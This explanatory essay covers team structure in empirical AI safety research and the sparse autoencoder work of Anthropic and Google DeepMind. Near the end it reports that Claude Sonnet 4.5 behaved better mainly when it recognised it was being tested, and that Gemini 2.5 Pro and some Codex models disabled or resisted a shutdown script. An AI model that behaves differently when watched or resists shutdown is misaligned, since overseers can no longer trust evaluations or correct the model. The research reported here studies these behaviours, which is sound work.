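# Team structures that let a few research leads direct many engineers in empirical AI safety work

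## What research leads and engineers do, and what limits the number one lead can direct

Empirical AI safety research studies the risks of AI systems by running experiments on models, mostly large language models. It needs both research leads and research engineers. A lead chooses the questions, designs the main experiments and judges what the results show. An engineer builds the software and runs the experiments, and how much say engineers have over what the team tries varies a good deal between organizations. Employers mostly report that people who can do the lead's job are scarcer than engineers, so several organizations have looked for ways to have each lead direct more engineers. The number a lead can direct depends largely on the lead's time.

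Job titles are a poor guide to who decides what. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, advertised for a research scientist and a research engineer in nearly the same words: both would design and run experiments on language models, build the tooling and turn results into papers. The main difference was that the scientist would "lead and execute" research, while the engineer would work closely with the centre's researchers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists building tools, writing scripts for test questions and contributing ideas to papers among an engineer's typical projects. Palisade Research's *Research Lead* role includes writing code as well as guiding the team's direction and mentoring its researchers.

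### Who decided what in three projects

Better evidence comes from the notes at the end of many papers in which a team records who did which part.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) is an example of interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. It studies a Google DeepMind language model that writes by refining a whole block of text over many passes, instead of adding one word at a time. Between passes, the model carries forward vectors, long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, so it might reason in ways that its written output does not reveal. The team estimated the longest chain of computation that runs without passing through a readable state. That chain is 28.6 times as long as in Gemma 4, the corresponding ordinary model, if the vectors count as unreadable, and 1.1 times as long if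 they count as readable. The team then cut each vector down to its few most likely tokens (words or pieces of words) and reran a set of standard benchmarks. Eight tokens per position were enough to keep the model's full performance.

Rohin Shah, an adviser, had the idea of measuring the chain, and Bilal Chughtai ran the measurement. Neel Nanda, the primary adviser, had the idea of cutting down the vectors, and Joshua Engels, who led the project, obtained the result. Janos Kramar wrote the software that first made interpretability work on this model possible. Callum McDougall built the tool for visualizing the model's passes and also discovered several of the model's odd behaviours, including a tendency to go back and correct itself. No lead could have assigned him that discovery in advance. At least three people shared the lead's job, as defined above, and McDougall did some of it while also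 building tools.

Ranks can be much clearer in work on evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is a set of long tasks for AI systems that operate a computer. It measures skill rather than safety, but its contribution list is unusually explicit. Tao Yu started and supervised the project, shaped the overall design and supplied ideas for tasks. Three co-leads split the task design, task review, experiments and rebuilding of websites for the test. Below them, each core contributor annotated at least five tasks. Core contributors therefore made choices within a task, while the supervisor chose what the whole set should measure.

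Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) red-teamed medical language models. Seven people conceived the study, and two of them then designed the framework, programmed the automated attacks, ran the main experiments and drafted the paper. Eight more helped integrate existing benchmarks, devise prompt variations and process the data. A group with clinical and safety expertise refined what the attacks should look for, such as breaches of privacy or invented facts. Four senior people jointly supervised the project. Because the same pair did both the design and the engineering, they didn't have to explain the design to a separate engineer, but they did most of the work themselves.

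Contribution notes are limited as evidence because teams write them to assign credit, and none of these three lists how many hours the senior people spent.

### What employers report as scarce

MATS Research, which runs a training programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors, has twice interviewed employers about the staff they need. In 2024 it interviewed 31 people and sorted researchers into three types that the field still uses. Connectors start new lines of research, Iterators run experiments quickly within a line someone else has set, and Amplifiers manage people and projects to raise everyone's output. Safety teams at the large AI companies mostly wanted experienced Iterators to work through a backlog of experiments, while organizations of ten to thirty staff most wanted Amplifiers. Many interviewees asked for roughly fifty Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or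 two Connectors.

MATS had started that round to investigate the common claim that AI safety lacks research leadership above all. It found the claim partly right. Research leadership was mainly lacking at medium-sized organizations, and even there people skills often mattered more than research vision. About eighteen months later, Ryan Kidd of MATS still called Amplifiers the low-hanging fruit for building up the field, on the podcast Into AI Safety.

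The 2026 study puts more weight on seniority. It draws on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, and identifies a shortage of senior people who can supervise and mentor as a major bottleneck for technical organizations. Money does not remove this bottleneck, because each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality drops. Organizations respond by hiring people who need almost no supervision, which protects the seniors' time but turns away juniors who might have become seniors later. Some large organizations did have people free to supervise, but internal rules on headcount stopped them from hiring. The interviewees also expected AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks by themselves, to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years.

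Both rounds synthesize interviews. MATS picked the organizations from its own knowledge of the field, and for the 2026 study one person, John Teichman, conducted all the interviews and wrote them up. Nobody counted how many juniors each senior had or established at what number quality starts to drop. Other sources agree, but they are less independent than they look. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that employers struggle most to find people who can own and lead work independently. The review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, compiled in late April 2026, singles out research managers as particularly hard to find, but it relies on MATS and BlueDot for the wider shortage of senior researchers, and it warns that many published sources are outdated or unreliable. MATS and BlueDot also train people for these jobs, so they have some stake in which shortages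 get attention.

In *Survey results* (2025), by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, 38 leaders put chief of staff among their hardest roles to fill. This is a shortage of people who build organizations, who are closer to the Amplifier type than to the research lead. Supervision seems to be short in many places, but it is much less clear whether the missing supervisors need to be outstanding researchers. Meanwhile, the supply of juniors keeps growing, and the April review expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026.

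### Supervision time

Supervision time is the number of hours a research lead spends per week directing and checking one person's work. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a lead has 20 hours a week for supervision and spends the rest on writing, hiring and their own experiments. The number of people the lead can direct is 20 divided by the supervision time.

| Supervision time per person | People one lead can direct | Pairs of engineers who may need to coordinate |
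|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 5 | 10 |
| 2 hours | 10 | 45 |
| 1 hour | 20 | 190 |

The few real figures are close to those in the top row. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), an interpretability project, one person managed the work, planned the paper and was the main contact for three contributors. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, advertised for a *Head of Engineering (Research)* to expand its technical staff from 15 to 30 and its research groups from three to five, or five to six people per group. FAR.AI expected the job to be 90% management. These are only two cases, and the groups may be small for reasons other than the lead's limited time.

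The table has a third column because dividing 20 hours by the supervision time leaves out coordination among the engineers. Not every pair in a team of 20 needs to talk, but people who share a codebase or a dataset disrupt each other's work, and when two of them disagree about how to score an answer, the lead usually has to decide. The 20 hours for direction therefore shrink as the team grows.

It also leaves out errors that are found late. If an engineer writes a scoring script on Monday that counts refusals as correct answers, the team may lose a day's work if the lead looks at the raw output daily, or a week's if the lead only gets an hour's summary each Friday. With only the summary, the lead may never notice the error if the final number looks plausible. Cutting supervision from four hours to one saves three hours per person only if the lead would not have caught a mistake in the hours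 cut. In safety research, such errors can do more than waste time, since a faulty test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

### Four ways to need less of it

Organizations that want more than five or six engineers per lead can try four main methods: an acceptance test, shared software, a layer of managers or team leaders, and tasks divided into self-contained pieces.

An acceptance test is an agreed check that tells whether a piece of work is good enough without the lead redoing it. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes such a check in one part of a joint exercise by government AI institutes. The institutes gave two AI agents tasks that covered two risks in eight languages, and scored every run as a pass or a fail. The scoring rules listed the ways to fail. For instance, an agent failed a malicious task if it carried out the harmful activity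 even in part. Two language models and a set of human annotators applied the rules. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Singapore's institute led the strand on leaked information and fraud, wrote the guides for annotators and led the analysis. With a good guide, an annotator can settle most cases without asking the lead institute.

However, someone senior has to check that the guide is right. One question in the exercise was how well language models work as judges at all, and France's team tried a different prompt for the judge as well as extra metrics. So a lead who relies on an acceptance test still has to spend time on it, mostly in advance. That is worthwhile if many pieces of work will go through the same test, but for a single unusual experiment it is probably quicker to check the work directly.

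The same exercise was easy to divide into self-contained pieces, because the people scoring one language need not wait for the results in another. The DiffusionGemma study would have been harder to divide. Three people share the credit for finding that the model sometimes writes down a digit, uses it to work out later numbers, and then replaces it, so that the digit never appears in the answer. When several people have to look at the same strange output before anyone understands it, giving each of them a separate piece may prevent them from working it out together.

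Shared software also reduces the time a lead spends supervising. When a common tool loads the model, runs the test and stores the output in one format, new engineers have fewer set-up questions, and the lead can read everyone's results without first learning how each person stored them. Kramar's infrastructure for DiffusionGemma is a small example. However, someone has to build the tool first, and a fault in it affects every experiment that uses it.

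Adding a layer of managers or team leaders does the most to increase the number of engineers a lead can direct. The lead in the illustration could spend 4 hours a week on each of five team leaders, each of whom directs five engineers, and so reach 25 engineers with the same 20 hours. *SafeWork-R1* (2025), a large project to build a safer language model, had a more elaborate structure, with four project managers and seven defined roles, from a scientific director through leads of workstreams and sub-teams down to contributors "partially involved" in the work. With an added layer, however, the lead hears about most experiments second-hand, and a team leader may either catch an error or make it harder for the lead to notice. Team leaders may also be hard to find. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* holds that a great research manager need not be a great researcher, which would widen the pool,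 but the same review finds that such managers are already scarce.

### Shared context

All four devices work better when engineers can make small decisions as the lead would have made them. To do that, they need shared context, which is the unwritten knowledge of past attempts, dead ends and aims that a team shares. With it, an engineer can tell which surprising result is worth another day of work and which is a familiar bug, without having to ask or guess.

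In a list of open problems, Engels and colleagues report that they struggled to get a standard technique for reading a model's intermediate layers to work on DiffusionGemma, and that they do not know why. A newcomer who reads this can avoid the same false start. But most failed attempts are never published, and only the people who made them remember them. The same team credits three people partly for helping the others understand the model and the decisions behind its design. Passing on this context took time from people who knew the system well, and their time was already scarce.

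Writing all the context down would help, but the person who has it often cannot tell which part a newcomer lacks until the newcomer makes a mistake. Judging whether someone has acquired it also takes time. Employers in the 2026 MATS Research study thought three-month fellowship projects were often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. If bringing in one engineer takes a lead 40 hours over the first two months (again an illustrative figure), that is about 5 hours a week, a quarter of the 20 hours available for direction. Four newcomers at once would take all 20 hours, leaving none for the existing team.

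## Anthropic's interpretability team and the scaling of dictionary learning

Anthropic's interpretability team needed little engineering for its early papers. By 2024 it was advertising for engineers, because dictionary learning, which had worked on a very small model, now had to work on a commercial one. Dictionary learning breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can read. The team has published the engineering problems that followed and notes on who solved them, so its work helps show which tasks a research lead can hand over and which still need the lead's judgment.

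### How dictionary learning works

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, the activations of its neurons, and computes further lists from it layer by layer. Most neurons do not stand for a single concept, so researchers cannot read these lists directly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

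A likely reason is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction, a particular mix of many neurons. In Latent Space's podcast interview *The Utility of Interpretability*, team member Emmanuel Ameisen pictures two neurons as a plane, with five concepts laid out like the spokes of a wheel. The directions overlap a little, but this does not matter much as long as few concepts are present at once.

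The team uses dictionary learning to try to recover these directions, which it calls features. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network made up of an encoder and a decoder. For each feature, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's value by that feature's direction and adds up the results. The sum should reproduce the original activations.

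Here is a made-up example with two neurons and three features. The two activations are 3 and 4, written (3, 4).

| Feature | Direction | Encoder's sum for (3, 4) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 4 − 2×3 = −2 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 3×3 + 4×4 − 20 = 5 | 5 |

Only C is active, so the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exactly right. If the activations were (5, 0), the sum for C would be 15 − 20 = −5, so C would stay at zero and only A would be active.

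Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature values

The number λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes active features. With λ = 0.1, the loss in the example is 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Features A and B could also have rebuilt (3, 4), with values of 3 and 4. Both solutions would have a loss of zero without the penalty, but with it the second has a loss of 0.7. Training therefore tends towards solutions with few features active at a time, and these are usually easier to interpret.

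The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. If the value of C drops from 5 to 4.95, the squared error rises to 0.0025 but the penalty falls to 0.495, and the total of 0.4975 is slightly lower than the original 0.5. So the trained network systematically underestimates how active its features are.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one run with 4,096 features closely. Adam Jermyn scored a random sample of features by hand, giving each up to 14 points on criteria such as how well its strongest examples fitted his interpretation. The team had looked for a single metric to judge whether a run had worked, but had not found a satisfactory one.

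Bricken and colleagues already saw that size would be a problem. For a layer with 10,000 neurons, an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron would have a million features. Each feature needs 10,000 weights in the encoder and 10,000 in the decoder, so the autoencoder would have 20 billion weights for that layer alone. They concluded that much of the field's agenda would now depend on solving "a difficult engineering and scaling problem".

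In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three autoencoders on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Many of the autoencoders' features were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features trained | Share dead | Features left, approximately |
|---|---|---|
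| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Anthropic's later claim to have found "tens of millions" of features looks generous. The largest autoencoder had 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. Some of the dead features may be rare rather than useless, and the team expected better training to reduce their number.

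One live feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Another responded to security flaws in code. When the team held this feature at five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote a short program with a memory error that it did not otherwise make. Templeton and colleagues said they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. Doubts on that point later led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to turn away from sparse autoencoders.

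Runs of this size took too much computation to repeat with many settings, so the team trained many smaller autoencoders and found that the lowest loss fell in a regular curve as it used more computation. It used this curve to choose how long to train the largest one. Because the loss served as an acceptance test for this purpose, an engineer could work on lowering it without asking a lead about every run.

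However, a lower loss did not always mean better features. To deal with shrinkage, the team tried a different sparsity penalty, which improved its usual measures but made the features harder to interpret, for unknown reasons. An engineer told only to improve those measures would have kept the change. The team caught the problem because people also looked at the features.

### Shuffling 100 terabytes

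The autoencoder is trained on activations, which the team collects by running the language model over a large amount of text. Activations from the same passage resemble each other, so the team must shuffle them before training. A blog post from the trading firm Jane Street, *how to shuffle a big dataset*, explains why with an extreme case. A network trained on 50,000 pictures of cats and then 50,000 of dogs first learns to label everything a cat and then to label everything a dog.

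At first the data fitted on one graphics processor and shuffling was trivial. When the data outgrew it, the team could have built a system for datasets of any size but chose something quicker to write, according to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024). The team chose a random order for the whole dataset and split the work into K jobs, each producing one Kth of the shuffled data. The items each job needed were scattered throughout the dataset, so every job read all of it and kept only its own share.

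By the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team had 100 terabytes (TB) of activations, and shuffling them could take days. The shuffle was split into K jobs, each of which read all 100 TB. Anthropic does not give K, but if each job could hold 100 gigabytes (GB) in memory, the shuffle would need 1,000 jobs, which would read a total of 100,000 TB to produce 100 TB of output.

The replacement extends Jane Street's method from two passes to as many as the data require. With 100 GB of memory per job and 100 output files from each, it works as follows:

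1. A thousand jobs each read a different 100 GB, shuffle it in memory and cut it into 100 files of 1 GB. The files numbered 1 from all the jobs add up to 1 TB, and together they will form the first hundredth of the final order. The same goes for the files numbered 2, and so on.
2. Each of these 100 groups is still too large for one job's memory. Ten jobs therefore repeat the procedure on each group, which leaves 10,000 groups of 10 GB.
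3. A group of 10 GB fits in memory, so a single job shuffles it and writes the result.

Each pass reads the whole dataset once, so three passes read 300 TB.

| Method | Data read to shuffle 100 TB |
|---|---|
| Every job reads everything, 100 jobs | 10,000 TB |
| Every job reads everything, 1,000 jobs | 100,000 TB |
| Three passes | 300 TB |

The multi-pass method also writes 300 TB instead of 100 TB, but this increase is small compared with the reading it saves. The difference in reading grows with the dataset. With ten times as much data, the old method would need ten times as many jobs, each reading ten times as much, so total reading would increase a hundredfold. Three passes are still enough for 1,000 TB, so the multi-pass method's reading would increase only tenfold.

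A shuffle can be split into passes without making the order less random. Jane Street's version sends each item to a random pile and then shuffles each pile. This is equivalent to giving every item a random number and sorting by it. With a thousand piles, the choice of pile sorts by the first three digits, and the shuffle within each pile sorts by the remaining digits. Jane Street found that fetching 220 million examples one at a time in random order would have taken 2.75 years, while the two-pass method took about a day.

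The 100 TB figure is uncertain. It assumes 100 billion lists of activations at one kilobyte each, while *Towards Monosemanticity* describes a dataset of 10 billion. A dataset of that size would take up 10 TB, so two passes would be enough and the jobs would read 20 TB in all.

Shuffling is a nearly ideal task for a lead to delegate. The solution was public, the goal can be stated in one sentence, and an engineer can tell whether the result is correct and fast without knowing anything about features. For the Claude 3 Sonnet work, Jonathan Marcus, with help from Tom Conerly, built a shuffle that could handle the larger dataset. Anthropic reports that the team has stopped thinking about shuffling since adopting the new method.

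### Finding examples for millions of features

A trained feature is only a direction, with no label attached. To find out what it responds to, a researcher looks at texts in which it is strongly active and at others in which it is less so. The team's visualization pipeline finds these texts in a dataset of 100 million tokens and puts them on a web page for each feature. One job could do this for a small autoencoder. For millions of features, the pipeline divides the work into four steps:

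1. Each job takes one slice of the text and one slice of the features. For every feature in its slice, it keeps the tokens with the highest activations, say the top 20, and ten times as many random tokens on which the feature is active.
2. New jobs, each responsible for some of the features, merge these lists. Nothing is lost, because a token in the top 20 for the whole dataset must also be in the top 20 for its own slice. With 1,000 slices, a job compares 20,000 candidates per feature instead of 100 million tokens.
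3. The researcher also wants to see how active the feature is on the words around each example. The activations needed to work this out lie scattered across the dataset, so another set of jobs reads the dataset slice by slice and copies what each group of features needs into a separate file.
4. Jobs for each group of features read their own file, calculate the feature's activity on the surrounding words and write the data for the web page.

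The team's original version had no third step, and its jobs could not easily read only the data they needed. Like the new shuffle, the fix has the jobs read all the data in order and regroup it before doing their main work.

Once the examples exist, someone still has to interpret them. For the larger model, the team had Claude 3 Opus do part of this work by rating, from 0 to 3, how well a text matched a feature's proposed description. This worked best for features with a concrete meaning, such as a bridge. Templeton and colleagues found abstract features harder to score, and people studied those individually. The pipeline saves a lead from searching for evidence, but it saves much less of the time spent judging that evidence for the features that matter most to safety, such as deception.

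### How the team divides the work

In June 2024 the team had 18 members and wanted to add at least five senior engineers and two team managers. It had no fixed division between research and engineering. Members would improve the system enough to run a larger experiment, then return to the research. Its boundaries with other teams were also loose, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* has 26 authors.

As a rule, the team also did not invest heavily in infrastructure for a research idea until the idea had shown some success, because many ideas fail. That is why it used a quick, simple version of the shuffle and replaced it only after it became painful to use. Strad, a newcomer to the field who summarized a video discussion among team members, reports that much of their work is deciding which code they will throw away and which deserves careful design.

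A line of research abandoned in 2023 shows how the rule can save engineering work. The team had hoped to train models without superposition, which would have made autoencoders unnecessary. Brian Chen trained models in which neurons typically fired alone, but found that the neurons still responded to several unrelated things. He then worked out a small counterexample that explained why. Robert Lasenby had built some tools to make these experiments easier, but the team had not yet built a large training system for the idea.

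The contribution notes of the two papers show who made such decisions. Tom Henighan led the dictionary learning project for both, after taking over an early version from Tristan Hume. Chris Olah gave research guidance and Shan Carter managed the team. But it was Trenton Bricken who pushed to use sparse autoencoders. He first implemented them, then spent a great deal of time with Adly Templeton testing settings and variants.

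By 2024 there was another layer of four people (Conerly, Jermyn, Joshua Batson and Henighan), who coordinated the paper's six sections. That is one coordinator for every six or seven authors, close to the five or six people per research group that FAR.AI planned for, though the comparison is loose because many authors worked on several sections.

The coordinators did technical work as well as supervising. Henighan wrote the first prototype of the software that manages jobs on the computing cluster, and Marcus built the version that the team used. Conerly argued for a standard set of baseline runs, which he and Marcus then built and ran regularly. These let anyone compare a new experiment against a control and notice when a code change had accidentally made results worse. Jack Lindsey, another author, ran experiments on how the loss fell as computation increased, built the interface for changing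 features inside Claude, and led the experiments that used it.

Even a change to the loss formula involved several people. An autoencoder can lower its sparsity penalty without becoming sparser by making its features' values small and their directions long, since the decoder multiplies the two. The 2023 version prevented this by fixing every direction at length one. Bricken proposed dropping that restriction and multiplying each value by the length of its direction in the penalty instead. He tested the idea in a related project, and Conerly and Templeton confirmed that it helped in this one.

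Ameisen thinks this mixing of roles is necessary. On Latent Space he said that having the idea is often not the hardest part, and that hardly anyone can hand an idea to an assistant for three months and wait for a report. The most productive people he has seen find the shortest way to test an idea, which mostly takes engineering skill. If he is right, a lead who gives up engineering to direct more people may get worse at choosing what to try. But he is one member of a team that hires people who can do both research and engineering, so his experience is weak evidence about teams organized differently.

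### Circuit tracing and the newer work

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active but not how one leads to another. To trace these connections, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the autoencoder with a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, while a transcoder predicts a block of neurons' output from its input. In the cross-layer version, a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of every later layer. The team can then substitute the transcoder for the model's own neurons and trace which features drive which others in a diagram called an attribution graph.

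In one example that Ameisen describes on Latent Space, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows a feature for Texas activating as an intermediate step toward the answer, Austin. When the team replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered Sacramento, so the intermediate step did affect the answer.

With the largest transcoder substituted in, an 18-layer test model gave the same most likely next token as the original in only 50% of cases, on prompts chosen to leave out the easy ones. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, so it cannot explain why the model moved information from one place to another. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The team's pruning procedure typically removes about nine in ten of the points while losing 20% of the behaviour explained, but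 the pruned graph often still has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of connections.

Training the transcoder takes a lot of resources, but the team does it only once and then uses the transcoder for every graph. Someone still has to spend time reading the graph for each prompt. The team built an interactive viewer to speed this up, but better infrastructure also makes graphs easier to produce, and each one needs a reader who can tell an important path from an incidental one.

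More recent work may reduce the reading. Anthropic writes on the team's page that it increasingly applies its methods to real models and can describe their inner workings in plain language. In one project, researchers trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into text. Anthropic also features the July 2026 global-workspace paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues on the page, and summarizes its finding as an emergent "mental workspace" in Claude, whose contents need not appear in what the model writes. If the plain-language descriptions prove accurate, people without years of practice could do more of the interpreting.

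Anthropic was still seeking engineers for the team in April 2026, when it advertised for a *Research Engineer, Interpretability*. The advertisement mentions collecting and shuffling petabytes (thousands of terabytes) of activations, and a system for editing a model's activations while it runs. Unlike the 2024 post, it also says that the team's methods now form part of safety audits of Anthropic's newest models, and that these audits have deadlines. Anthropic asks for at least five to ten years of software experience but no research experience, and wants engineers who can translate researchers' needs into engineering solutions. This suggests a clearer division of labour than in 2024, when members switched back and forth between research and engineering, although one advertisement is weak evidence that the whole team has changed.

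The team's latest known headcount is 18, from June 2024. Neither the vacancy nor the team's page gives a current number, and no other first-hand figure turned up. Author lists can't substitute for a headcount, because *Scaling Monosemanticity* had 26 authors when the team had 18 members. *Circuit Tracing* has 27 authors.

### Is engineering the bottleneck?

Anthropic called engineering a major bottleneck in 2024, and again in the 2026 vacancy. Both texts aim to recruit engineers, which is a reason to discount them. The prediction in *Towards Monosemanticity* is stronger evidence because it appeared in a research paper before the shortage became a recruiting message, though it comes from the same team. The shuffles that took days are better evidence still, because they show that software was delaying experiments. Anthropic itself says the shuffling problem was neither novel nor cutting-edge,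 and a public blog post contained most of the solution, but the team was short of people with time to apply it.

Engineers could not remove the other obstacles in the same way. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found only a tiny fraction of Claude 3 Sonnet's features. Finding all of them with existing methods would take more computation than training Claude had, so they called for much more efficient algorithms. They still had no objective test of whether a feature was right. They also suspected that many features are spread over several layers, and an autoencoder trained on one layer cannot properly capture such features. The cross-layer transcoder, which was partly a response to this problem, began as a research idea and then needed a great deal of engineering.

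The claim is most convincing for a team that studies its own company's largest models with a method that already works. It is weaker outside such companies because, as Ameisen points out, people can do useful interpretability research on small open models, sometimes on a laptop. Open-source tools also now provide some of the software that Anthropic had to write for itself. Anthropic's team seems to have been short of engineers at some times and of research ideas at others. It needed more engineers while it was scaling up the autoencoder, but when the autoencoder could not show how features interact, more engineers would have helped little until someone had worked out what to build next.

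## Google DeepMind's interpretability team and its turn away from sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also bet on sparse autoencoders. In the team's first progress update, in 2024, Google DeepMind gave it two main goals, scaling the method to larger models and doing more basic science on it. That summer the team released Gemma Scope, a large free collection of trained autoencoders. In 2025 it compared autoencoders on a practical task with a method that needs far less compute. The other method performed better, and the team moved most of its effort away from autoencoders.

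### What ten people built

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of language models that anyone can download. The autoencoders cover three places in every layer of the two smaller models, and a few layers of the largest. The team released over 2,000, counting versions with different levels of sparsity. Training them took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes (22,500 TB) of activations, over 200 times as much as Anthropic reported for its 2023 work.

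Few researchers outside the large companies could have paid for this. Earlier work on modern models had mostly covered a single layer, and much of it used models that outsiders could not study. After the release, a student could download an autoencoder for any layer of Gemma 2 9B, follow the team's tutorial and start looking at features, but still had to interpret them.

Three of the ten authors (Neel Nanda, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan) led and advised the project. Among the other seven, people often did both research and engineering. Senthooran Rajamanoharan developed the type of autoencoder used and led the training. Tom Lieberum designed the training code with Vikrant Varma and led the evaluations and the writing. János Kramár wrote much of the older software that the project was built on.

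The team shuffled activations only within buckets of about a million. It guessed that a perfect shuffle would not help much, though it never checked this systematically. If the guess was right, the team did not need an engineering project like Anthropic's multi-pass shuffle. It did work on reading data quickly, by having several training jobs for the same layer share one server so that each read from disk could serve several autoencoders.

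Rajamanoharan's design sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and the penalty counts active features instead of adding up their values. Lowering a value from 5 to 4.95 no longer reduces the penalty, so the incentive behind shrinkage is gone. The design reconstructed activations slightly better at a given sparsity, but people rated its features about as interpretable as those from two rival designs.

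Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on how to measure an autoencoder's quality. They listed tests on real tasks, "compared to fair baselines", among the open problems that Gemma Scope might help others solve, so most of that testing came after the scaling.

### The comparison with linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each of a model's activations by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and gives a positive classification if the total is above zero. Suppose a harmful prompt produces the activations (3, 4) and a harmless one produces (5, 0). A probe with weights of −1 and 2 and a constant of zero scores the first at −3 + 8 = 5 and the second at −5, so it classifies only the first as harmful. Training finds suitable weights from labelled examples. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a probe has about 3,500 weights, while an autoencoder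 with 131,000 features has around 900 million. However, the autoencoder needs no labels, and researchers can reuse it for many questions.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used both methods to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. For the autoencoders, they trained probes limited to one or a few features. They expected these probes to do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe with only a few meaningful features would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training set.

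The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The team made them harder by adding jailbreaks, wordings meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. It also turned some harmful-looking prompts into harmless ones, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. A further 3,850 examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless instructions absent from the probes' training data.

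The score in the table is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

| Method | Prompts like the training data | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Probe on one autoencoder feature | Much worse, even on the training data | Worse, though the best came close in some cases |
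| Probe on about 20 features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | Lower by 0.002 | Lower by 0.048 |

The last row suggests that the autoencoder had lost some information the probe needed. The team wondered whether Gemma Scope was at a disadvantage because its autoencoders had not trained on the model's own chat replies. Further training on chats closed only about half the gap.

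The comparison was also slightly unfair to the autoencoders because they exposed a flaw in the training data, and cleaning the data helped the linear probe too. While inspecting features, the team noticed that one for question marks separated the two training datasets very well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Without the autoencoders, the team might never have noticed the problem.

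Smith and colleagues did not know why the autoencoders did worse. The model may not represent harmful intent as a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would perform poorly. Or the model may have such concepts and the autoencoder may have learned them badly, which better training could fix. The team did not think this experiment alone justified changing direction, but other groups had recently reported poor results on related tasks.

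One of these was *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested probes on many datasets. It is not fully independent of the DeepMind team's work, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote it. Smith and colleagues also cite work at Anthropic that found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting biology-related misuse, but they decided to give basic research on autoencoders lower priority while keeping the method as a tool. They speculated that the field had invested too much in it.

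### The pragmatic approach

In December 2025, the team set out a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team no longer has the complete reverse-engineering of models as its main aim. It now wants to judge each project by its results on a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a safety problem expected in future ones. It also wants researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or training a probe, and to develop more complicated ones only if those fail.

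One of its examples comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector, a direction representing awareness of being tested, from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did not produce a better one. The vector might also have contained something that caused bad behaviour directly, though DeepMind's team doubts this.

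In another case, DeepMind researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The investigation needed no interpretability software. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

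The team says it made "significant tactical errors" with autoencoders in 2024, because it measured progress by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Nobody knew what reducing the reconstruction error would make possible. Like Anthropic's loss, the measure could serve as an acceptance test, but the team could keep improving its results on that measure without learning whether the method was useful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which discusses the parallel study, likewise warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on useful tasks.

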